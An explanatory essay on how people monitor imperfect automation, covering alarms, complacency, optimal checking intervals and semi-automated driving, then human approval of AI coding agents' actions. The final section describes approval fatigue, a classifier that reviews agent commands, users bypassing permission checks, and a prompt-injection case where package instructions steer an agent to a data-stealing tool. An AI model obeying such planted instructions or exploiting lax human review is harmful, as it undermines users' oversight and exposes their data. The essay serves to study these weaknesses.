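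Many of these false positives are what analysts call benign triggers, meaning that the software correctly found what it was looking for but there was a harmless reason for it. One analyst had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. Preventing these alarms would require information about what the customer sells, not better detection of the phrase. Analysts often lack such information too, particularly if they work for an outside firm. Some analysts at these firms said they reported anything suspicious to the customer because they feared fines or looking incompetent, which leaves the customer to sort out the false alarms.

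Ignoring an alert can be a reasonable decision. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule, which he credits to Yang, for when it is worth checking whether an alert is true. If a check always reveals the truth, checking is better than ignoring the alert when

PPV > cost of checking / (value of catching a fault + cost of missing one)

When the PPV is 4.5% and each check takes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile if catching a fault saves more than about 220 minutes of work. Many faults in a power plant or hospital would easily meet that standard, while many in an outdated printer would not. But this rule only works if the monitor has time for every worthwhile check. Checking all 209 alerts would take about 35 hours. If they all arrive in one shift, she has to ignore most of them, however serious the faults might be.

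Laboratory evidence suggests that people adjust their responses to how trustworthy alerts are. Schuler combined 22 studies in which people did another task while an imperfect aid watched for problems. For each ten-percentage-point increase in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, the share people acted on without checking rose by about seven percentage points, and people checked less. At a PPV of around 70%, they switched from mostly checking alerts to mostly obeying them, although only three of the studies measured checking after an alert.

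An experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which Schuler describes, found that people's responses to alarms depend heavily on whether they can check them. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms of varying quality. When they could not verify the alarms, most people either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%, and people ignored nearly all of them only when half or fewer were true. When they could look at the underlying data, these extremes became less common, except with the worst alarms. So people may ignore alarms partly because the display makes checking too slow, and not only because of the number of false alarms.

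Frequent false alarms also appear to make people worse at recognising true ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023) describes a study in which Dutt and colleagues trained people to judge security alerts. In training, 52% of the alerts were real for some people and 12% for others. Everyone then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The people trained with few real alerts caught fewer of the real ones and mistook more false alerts for real ones. If they had only become more sceptical, they would have made fewer mistakes of the second kind. They may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like, which would be a failure of training more than of attention.

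An analyst who decides to skip outdated-software alerts because they are never urgent is making a reasonable choice. If she closes a serious alert out of habit, before taking in what it is, her attention has failed. A low overall positive predictive value (the share of alerts that indicate a real problem) doesn't justify that failure. The Target alarm carried a high-risk rating and one team had already passed it on, so there was more reason to believe it than an average alert.

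### Omission and commission errors

People can also trust an aid too much. They make an omission error when they rely on the aid to flag problems and fail to respond to one it missed. They make a commission error when they comply with an instruction from the aid that is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task in which they tracked a target and responded to events on a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid was not perfect and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation 65% of the time.

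The 41% applies only to the few events that the aid missed. Rein and colleagues list the aid's hit rate as 94%, so if its users responded to everything it announced, they missed 41% of the remaining 6%, or about 2.5% of all events. Students without the aid missed about the same share. The aid may therefore have changed which events people missed more than how many. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the students had correct information in front of them and had been told to believe it.

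In the joystick experiment, by contrast, users of the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed. But that aid missed 80% of failures, its users knew it would, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. People have much less reason to keep watching an aid that misses 6%, and they get less practice at catching its misses. As with rare targets in visual search, improving the aid can make people more likely to miss each remaining error.

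Omission and commission errors may need different remedies. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute omission errors to complacency and commission errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without examining the evidence for it. A person who checks the gauges only after an alert could avoid every commission error but still miss problems that trigger no alert.

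### Cues that are hard to doubt

How an aid presents its advice affects how readily people accept it. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students kept responding to warnings that carried no information, even after long experience with them. These warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging.

Augmented-reality headsets can draw the cue onto the wearer's view of the world. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 students to study a picture of an object made of toy blocks and then find it among 48 similar objects around a room. In some trials, a green arrow in the headset pointed to the object. In others, a small map showed its location, or the picture stayed in view as an icon. For half the students, the aid was wrong one time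 in six. On those trials it indicated a lookalike, and the right answer was to report that the object was not in the room.

| | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Students with no cue were right 65% of the time. When the arrow was right, it saved students about ten seconds per search and made them more accurate. When it was wrong, they usually chose the lookalike. The map produced almost the same result. Students slowed down when a cue was wrong, so some must have had doubts.

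The arrow may have drawn attention so strongly that students barely examined what it pointed at, which is how Warden and colleagues interpret most of the errors. But students with the icon could compare the object with its picture, while those with the arrow had to compare it with a memory, so some of the difference may come from forgetting. Testing an arrow combined with the picture would show how much of the difference is due to forgetting.

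The arrow was the better aid on average, even with its errors. If it is wrong one time in six, its users are right in about 76% of searches, compared with 74% with the icon and 65% with no cue. A designer might still prefer the icon for a soldier choosing a target, because confidently choosing the wrong vehicle could be much worse than searching slowly.

### What overrating one's attention adds

People who overrate their attention will also misjudge how well they and an alert system perform together. Let H be the system's hit rate, C the share of true alerts that the monitor acts on, and W the share of the remaining faults that she catches by watching. Together they detect

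HC + (1 − HC)W

In the base-rate example, the system alerts the operator to 95% of faults (H). Suppose she acts on 70% of alerts, true or false, because so many are false. She then finds 66.5% of the faults through alerts. If her own watching catches 40% of the rest, she finds about 80% in total and misses 2 of the 10 faults. If she believes her watching catches 90% of the rest, she expects to find about 97% and miss only 0.3 of a fault, which underestimates the number of missed faults by a factor of six.

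This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that she is as likely to catch a fault after dismissing its alert as any other fault. Someone who has just decided that an alert is false may not look again. If she caught none of the faults whose alerts she dismissed, the total would be only about 69%.

Her belief about how many faults she catches by watching also affects whether ignoring alerts seems reasonable. If she acted on every alert, she would have to deal with about 63 more of them. If her watching catches 40% of faults, the extra work would catch 1.7 more faults, or one for every 37 extra alerts. If she thinks her watching catches 90%, she expects to catch only 0.3 more, or one for every 220 extra alerts. She might reasonably decide that catching a fault is worth 37 extra alerts but not 220. So even a person who weighs the extra work correctly can ignore too many alerts if she overestimates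 her own attention.

### Trust against self-confidence

The calculation shows what would happen if people weighed alerts against their own monitoring. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure both people's confidence in themselves and their use of the aid.

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant that they could switch between manual and automatic control. Participants repeatedly rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control. They generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't. This supports the idea that overconfident people use automation too little. But the participants were choosing how to control a plant, and people can be confident in their ability to do that without thinking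 they notice everything.

In a 2002 study closer to the case of alerts, Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs, with help from a machine or another person. According to Schuler, students favoured both kinds of help more when they knew how many errors the helper made. But across the experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were biased towards relying on themselves. Students also rated the machine more favourably than the human helper, yet were more likely to neglect its advice, so a questionnaire about trust would have been misleading about how they behaved.

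Other experiments show that people give good advice too little weight. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, students had a d′ of about 1 without the lights. With the better lights, this rose to between 2.1 and 2.4, but they would have reached 3.0 by doing what the lights indicated. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports a similar shortfall with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also displayed its level of certainty. People combined the aid's advice with their own judgement less efficiently than two people combine their judgements.

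Overconfidence would explain this, but so would distrust of the machine or a feeling that people should do the task themselves. Overconfidence cannot explain why students kept responding to worthless warnings or followed an aid when it contradicted gauges they knew to be correct. In those cases people gave a machine too much weight, and more self-confidence might have helped them.

Operators who overrate their own attention could also comply too little with alerts and rely too much on the system when it is silent. An operator who believes she would have noticed a real fault has a reason to dismiss an alert. She also has a reason not to check while the system is silent, since she expects to notice any fault it misses without looking for it. A single rating of trust in the aid could not reveal this pattern. Researchers would need to ask operators what share of unannounced faults they expect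 to catch, then compare the answers with how often they act on alerts and how often they check when there are none.

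## Checking automation too rarely

A person monitoring a system with good alerts can leave most of the checking to the machine, but she still has to check for faults that trigger no alert. She is complacent if she checks for them less often than the risk warrants. To show complacency, a researcher needs to know both how often the person checks and how often she should. The classic experiment counted the failures people caught instead of measuring either of these, and its designers took a low count as a sign of too little checking.

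### Busy people and steady machines

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, people kept a drifting target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. People had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The routine always caught 14 of them for some people and 9 for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

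After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were doing much worse than people whose automation varied in reliability. On average, the constant group caught 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the variable group caught 82%. The rarity of the misses cannot explain the difference, because for some people in the constant group the automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, more than the variable group's average of four and a half. The changes in reliability seem to have kept people checking the automation.

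When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether the automation was constant or variable. So the failures were easy to see, and people missed them because they were also flying the plane and managing the fuel.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The manual tasks get worse as soon as the person neglects them, whereas the automated one usually carries on as before. Each skipped check that does no harm makes it easier to skip the next. A person could become complacent in this sense without being lazy or trusting machines blindly, just by going a little too far with the sensible policy of attending to whatever needs attention most.

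In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays at once. They caught fewer of the automation's failures when they had more to do, and they overlooked its misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss doesn't draw attention to the failure, so people find it only if they decide to look.

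### Whether experience protects people

People mostly learn from experience with a machine that works well that checking it is unnecessary. In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored a system less well as they gained experience with it, and also when it was more reliable. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not cure it. They also think that neither training nor instructions can prevent the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice.

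Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a more specific kind of training in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half the participants saw it go wrong during training. That half later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. So seeing failures probably helps more than just being warned about them, at least over the few hours such an experiment lasts. The experiment did not test whether the benefit would last through a year without another failure, which is what the operator of a reliable plant would experience.

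This experiment also measured complacency better than a count of missed failures would have. The simulation recorded which readings each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and the researchers knew which readings were needed to verify it. They could therefore tell when someone had checked too little, even if the aid was right. People who followed the aid's false advice tended to be those who had checked least, but some people checked too little and still avoided the error.

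### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Most monitoring jobs have no list of necessary readings. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a low detection rate doesn't prove complacency, because a monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. For example, suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears. A monitor who does nothing wrong, but whose other duties allow her to look at the gauge only once every 30 seconds, will catch a third of these faults. That is the same detection rate as the constant groups had in the 1993 experiment.

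They also thought the word "complacency" put the blame in the wrong place, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, shows how freely investigators use the label. When Britain's rail accident investigators classified incidents involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them. Aerossurance notes that it may have been a convenient box to tick. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back along the track in the morning with trains running and nothing had happened, so they did the same after lunch. The team agreed that they had been complacent. One could also say that they had drawn too strong a conclusion from a single safe walk, which is more useful because it identifies something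 that training could change.

The objection is strongest for very reliable machines. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only one miss, which 34% of people identified, and one false alarm, which 67% identified. Constantly watching a feed that so seldom goes wrong would waste a great deal of effort, so even an ideal monitor might have been looking elsewhere when the miss occurred. The 66% who didn't identify it may therefore not have been complacent.

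### A standard for how often to look

A simple calculation gives a standard to compare people with. In it, a monitor looks at a machine once every T hours, and each look takes k in time or effort. Faults arise at random at a rate of r per hour, and every hour a fault goes unnoticed causes a loss of L. If a fault is present, each look catches it with probability p.

A fault will begin, on average, halfway between two looks, so it waits T/2 for the first look after it. If she misses it then, it waits another T for the next look, and so on. She needs 1/p looks on average to catch it, of which 1/p − 1 come after the first, so

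average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Her looks cost k/T per hour and the delays cost rL times the average delay. The total is

cost per hour = k/T + rLT(1/p − 1/2)

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when the interval is

T* = √(k / [rL(1/p − 1/2)])

Because of the square root, the best interval between looks grows more slowly than the machine's reliability. If a machine becomes ten times as reliable, its monitor should look about a third as often. A monitor who looked only a tenth as often would be complacent by this standard, and her total cost would be about 74% above the minimum.

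The formula also shows what happens when a monitor overrates her attention. Suppose a look takes one minute, a fault arises once in 100 hours, and each hour of delay in catching it does as much harm as ten wasted hours of work. The monitor believes she catches a fault on 95% of looks, but she actually catches it on 40%.

| | Interval between looks | Average delay in finding a fault | Cost per hour |
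|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects | 33 minutes | 18 minutes | 3.6 minutes of work |
| What happens | 33 minutes | 66 minutes | 8.4 minutes of work |
| The best she could do if she knew that p was 0.40 | 17 minutes | 35 minutes | 6.9 minutes of work |

She waits about 1.9 times as long as she should between looks. Her total cost is only about 21% above the minimum, because looking less saves some effort. But that cost is about 2.3 times what she expected, and faults go unnoticed for 3.6 times as long as she expected. These ratios depend only on the two values of p, not on the particular costs in the example.

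So most of the lost work comes from her poor detection rather than from her mistaken belief about it. Correcting the belief would save her 1.5 minutes of work per hour, while a clearer display that let her catch 95% of faults per look would save 4.8. But she has no reason to want the clearer display, because she thinks she already detects faults that well.

The 21% figure is reassuring only if the person who does the checking also bears the harm from a late discovery. That harm usually falls not on the operator but on her employer, a patient or a passer-by. They gain nothing when she checks less often, and the harm to them has nearly doubled because the average delay has risen from 35 minutes to 66.

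A long interval between checks is also weak evidence that an operator overrates her attention, because other mistakes would lead to the same interval. An operator who judged her attention correctly would still wait twice as long as she should if she gave the harm to others only about a quarter of its proper weight, or if she thought faults were four times rarer than they are. It is easy to underestimate the fault rate, because the machine in the example will run for 100 hours without a fault more than a third of the time. The machine will seem even more reliable if the operator misses some faults and never hears of them.

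### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes that faults are rare enough that a second one hardly ever arises before the monitor finds the first. It leaves out false alarms by the monitor and assumes that every look takes the same effort. It also assumes evenly spaced looks, which is supported by a biological model of animals watching for predators. *Prey scan at random to evade observant predators* (2001) reports that when predators attack at random times, an animal is safest if it looks up at constant intervals. Real animals look up irregularly, perhaps because a predator that watches its prey could exploit a regular pattern. A fixed schedule is suitable for engine faults, but would be a mistake against a burglar or hacker, who might watch the monitor and exploit the pattern.

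The assumption that looks are independent matters more. It means that a monitor who has missed a fault once is as likely as before to notice it at the next look. This is roughly right if she misses faults because her thoughts wander. But she may instead catch 40% of faults at the first look and never recognise the other 60%, however often she looks, because she doesn't know what they look like. In the example, her best interval would then be about 55 minutes, so looking every 33 minutes would be too often. Whether an overconfident monitor should look more often therefore depends on why she misses faults.

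Delay may also be harmless until a deadline and very harmful after it. If a fault causes an accident unless someone catches it within ten seconds, and checking always reveals it, then checking every 20 seconds prevents half the accidents and checking every ten seconds prevents all of them. Checking more often gains nothing, so if checking is worth the effort at all, the best interval is ten seconds, whether faults are common or rare.

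A deadline of this kind would produce Bagheri and Jamieson's result in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They worked out how people should divide their looks between tasks in a simulated flight with one automated task, and concluded that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation looked less efficiently, which fits the idea that they were complacent. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have moved them further from the best strategy. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Their conclusion, like any of this kind, depends on the penalties they assigned, but it directly answers Moray and Inagaki's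 demand for a standard and goes against the usual reading of these experiments.

Engineers were working on the general problem long before anyone measured complacency. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gave a procedure for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between samples of its inputs. It involves estimating, for each possible wait, how much the next sample is likely to improve the supervisor's control, then choosing the wait with the highest expected payoff. Sheridan's supervisor adjusts the controls after every sample, so waiting does harm because his information goes out of date, not because a fault goes undetected. The trade-off is still the same, since sampling more often takes more effort and waiting longer does more harm, and the best interval lies between constant watching and neglect. The procedure works with any payoff function,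 so it can also handle a deadline.

In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) found that people checked more often than was optimal, the opposite of complacency. Participants had to predict a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each sample as well as for their errors. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when long intervals were best. Because the signal kept changing, anyone who waited too long found out at the next sample how far off their prediction was. When someone checks a machine that rarely fails, they usually find that all is well and learn that they could have waited longer. This difference might explain why people check too much in one case and too little in the other, but no single experiment has compared the two.

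People can also look often enough overall but divide their looks badly. The three displays in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, so the worst failed six times as often as the best. If all failures were equally harmful and equally easy to see, people following the square-root rule would look at the worst display about two and a half times as often as the best. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at all three about equally. They may not have learned how reliable each display was, or may have found it simpler to take turns. Either way, they gave the unreliable display too little attention relative to the reliable one, a problem that would be missed by saying only that they "trusted the automation too much".

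### How much each look takes in

People can save effort by looking at a display less often or by examining less of it each time. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) observed people examining less. Participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI system told them whether it had found a fault, and in half the experiment it also drew a box around the fault's supposed location. The boxes made people faster, and they helped when the system had found the fault and marked it correctly. But when the system correctly reported a fault and boxed an intact area, people spent less time searching the rest of the mould, looked at the real fault less often, and made more errors.

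In the formula, the box lowered k, the effort of a look, but it also lowered p for any fault outside the box. An inspector who noticed only that each check was quicker might think she was checking more efficiently. The effect varied widely because participants differed a great deal in how they divided their attention. Müller and colleagues also describe earlier work on mammograms in which computer-drawn marks helped weaker readers and made stronger ones worse. A hospital that measured only its readers' average performance might miss both effects.

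Eye movements matter because an inspector can miss a fault for several reasons. She may never have looked at it, in which case she may have been complacent in the sense of this section. She may have looked without taking it in, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla, or she may have seen the deviation and decided it was not a fault. Someone who checks constantly can still make the last two errors, and the clearest evidence of them comes from cars.

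### Drivers who look away

Millions of people now commute in partly automated cars, which put them in a situation similar to the 1993 experiment. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The driver's other tasks are mostly ones she has chosen, such as reading a message.

Drivers watch less as they get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could keep itself in the middle of its lane. Reagan and colleagues reported in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021) that these drivers were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers is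 a small group, but the change is in the direction Bailey and Scerbo's experiments suggest.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2021) examined 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot and took over. Drivers spent less time looking at the road before they took over than afterwards, and more time looking at things unrelated to driving. They did not compensate with longer glances at the road.

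Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to both studies. A driver whose car steers itself can reasonably look at the road somewhat less than one who is steering, so a drop in looking doesn't establish that she looks too little. A stricter test is whether drivers react when they need to. Fridman and colleagues tried this in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), using recordings of 21 Teslas that covered about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off, many in difficult situations, and concluded that drivers had stayed fairly vigilant. This is evidence against the view that drivers generally stop supervising, but the researchers started from the occasions when drivers took over. Their sample would have missed any case where a driver should have intervened, didn't, and avoided a crash by luck.

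In the final minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down about once every eight seconds, so she also looked up about that often. But her last glance down took up most of the few seconds between the system's detection of the pedestrian and the impact. With so little time to react, one long glance is enough to prevent a timely response, and an average over the whole trip would not reveal it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The operator was complacent by any plausible weighing of a glance at a phone against a pedestrian's life.

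The investigation also supports Moray and Inagaki's point about design. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Uber's system was designed to wait a second after detecting an imminent collision before acting, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The company had therefore removed or delayed nearly everything that might have made up for a lapse by the operator. The operator's neglect and the company's both help explain the collision, and neither excuses the other.

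### Drivers who look and do not act

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, designed an experiment in which drivers would be watching the road when the automation failed. On a test track, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag, and the automated car did not respond. In some versions, the car reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and these reminders worked. The researchers had also explained the system's limits to some drivers and told them they were responsible for supervising it.

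Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it, despite the reminders and instructions. According to Victor and colleagues, these drivers had come to expect the car to deal with the obstacle and didn't understand that they needed to act. That explains the crashes better than inattentional blindness does, since the obstacle filled the lane they were watching and was not an unexpected object in the corner of the scene. But the experiment cannot rule it out in every case, because people can look at something without taking it in.

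The obstacles were soft dummies on a test track, so drivers may have felt safer than they would on a motorway, and some may have thought a garbage bag was not worth braking for. The car had also driven faultlessly for half an hour, which gave them good evidence that it could cope. Most drivers still intervened, which shows that there was enough time to do so.

Inagaki and Itoh (2013) distinguish overtrust, a mistaken judgement about the situation, from overreliance, a mistaken choice of action. A driver overtrusts the car if she thinks it has seen an obstacle when it hasn't, and overrelies on it if she knows it might not see an obstacle but looks at her phone anyway. They also consider what the driver hopes to gain from relying on the system and how much time there is to intervene. The Tempe operator's job existed only because the car could fail, so overreliance seems to describe her case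 better, though nobody can be sure what she believed. Victor's drivers overtrusted the car, so they waited for it to brake.

In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems required the driver's supervision. Survey answers may not match behavior on the road, and the three companies attract different customers. But the large differences between brands suggest that drivers learn what to expect from how a system behaves and how its maker describes it.

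The Tempe operator briefly let the time between looks (T) grow too long. The drivers who crashed in Victor's study were looking almost constantly, so their T was close to zero, but their chance of recognizing the fault that mattered (p) was very low. Looking more often could not have helped them, because they would have had the same expectation each time. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have detected the operator's glances at her phone, but it would have rated Victor's drivers as attentive until they crashed.

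The two failures also differ in what they show about how people judge themselves. Someone who glances at her phone may be relying on her ability to notice trouble in time, and a more accurate view of her attention might keep her eyes on the road. Victor's drivers misjudged the car. They had not missed anything, so even a driver who knew exactly how much she tends to miss could have made the same mistake.

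## Human approval of AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running commands and editing files. People who supervise agents often step in only when the software stops for permission. Many coding agents pause before a step that could do damage, show the user the command, and wait for a yes or no. Users therefore don't have to remember when to check, which is one of the difficulties of monitoring a machine. But nearly every request is harmless, so people may start approving them without reading them. Developers and researchers call this decline in scrutiny approval fatigue.

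### What an overseer needs

Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder. She can stop a mistake only if she has the authority to refuse, information about what the folder contains, the competence to understand the command, time to check it, and enough attention to notice that something is wrong. These needs are easy to neglect because an approval looks the same in the records whether or not they were met. Time alone can be a serious obstacle. If each request takes 30 seconds to check properly, 200 requests a day will take her an hour and 40 minutes.

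Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the Act in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or disregard them, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

These provisions cover authority and information, and they mention automation bias, which can lead someone who has both to approve a bad output. But Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that training or instructions could prevent the bias, so requiring people to stay alert to it may achieve little. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely cover whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision.

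The requirement does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law moved the start date for one group of high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws is 2 August 2028. Systems in the first group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. An ordinary coding agent falls outside both groups, so its maker and users largely decide how much oversight it gets.

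### One dangerous command

The most direct measurement of how well people review an agent's requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited and paid. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

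The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier reviews each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those figures:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
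|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of the ones it missed. The 5% rate is based on only those six commands, but the difference suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, which makes a person a poor backup.

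Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

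Fatigue during the session also explains few of the misses, as with Mackworth's clock-watchers. If testers had blocked 17% throughout the session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. The low-prevalence effect probably contributed, but people searching for rare tools in Wolfe's experiment missed only 30% of them. Those people knew what they were looking for, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task and may already have had a habit of approving such prompts.

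### Testing the comparison

The testers had little to lose, since the files belonged to a research vendor. They might reasonably have approved commands that they would refuse on their own computers, so the 13.6% figure may understate how well developers protect their own work. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage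 would be lower even if it were no safer.

A fair comparison also requires false alarm rates, which Anthropic did not publish. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much they could matter. If the testers wrongly rejected 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, and the classifier would have to block about two-thirds of harmless commands for its sensitivity to be that low. If they wrongly rejected only 0.1%, their d′ was about 2.0, and the classifier would have to block about 22% to match it.

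In practice, the classifier seems to block far fewer actions. Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, found a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions, and a session usually contains many actions. The missing rates are therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking, but a developer would still want those rates before deciding whether the classifier is worth the interruptions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agents run for longer without interruption. The gap would also be wider if the dangerous commands chosen for the test happened to suit the classifier. In a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent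 confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Willison gives an example in which attention would help little. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the tool that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks routine, so a developer who read it carefully could still approve it for lack of information. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it measures how people perform when the text of the prompt is enough to reveal the danger.

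Anthropic does not report asking the testers how many dangerous commands they expected to catch. The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests, but it does not establish whether they realize this. A tester who expected to block one in ten would have been about right. Anthropic could have asked testers beforehand to estimate how many they would catch, mixing the question with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

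### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish this. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9%. The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent had at some point either told the software not to ask again about such commands or bypassed the permission checks altogether.

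Some users might switch off approval prompts because they trust the agent and assume they will notice if anything goes wrong. Others might do so because they know they don't read the prompts and see no point in pretending. Users in the second group may be reckless, but they have an accurate view of their own attention. It is impossible to tell the two groups apart from their settings files.

People look harder at plans than at permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done. A permission prompt interrupts the user during other work and may show a command they only half understand. The same person could therefore review plans attentively but commands carelessly, so designers could move more of the review to the planning stage.

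However, users who reject a plan may often just want the work done differently, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that they noticed a danger. To measure how well people detect danger in plans, an experimenter would need to put a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people noticed it, as the vendor did with commands.

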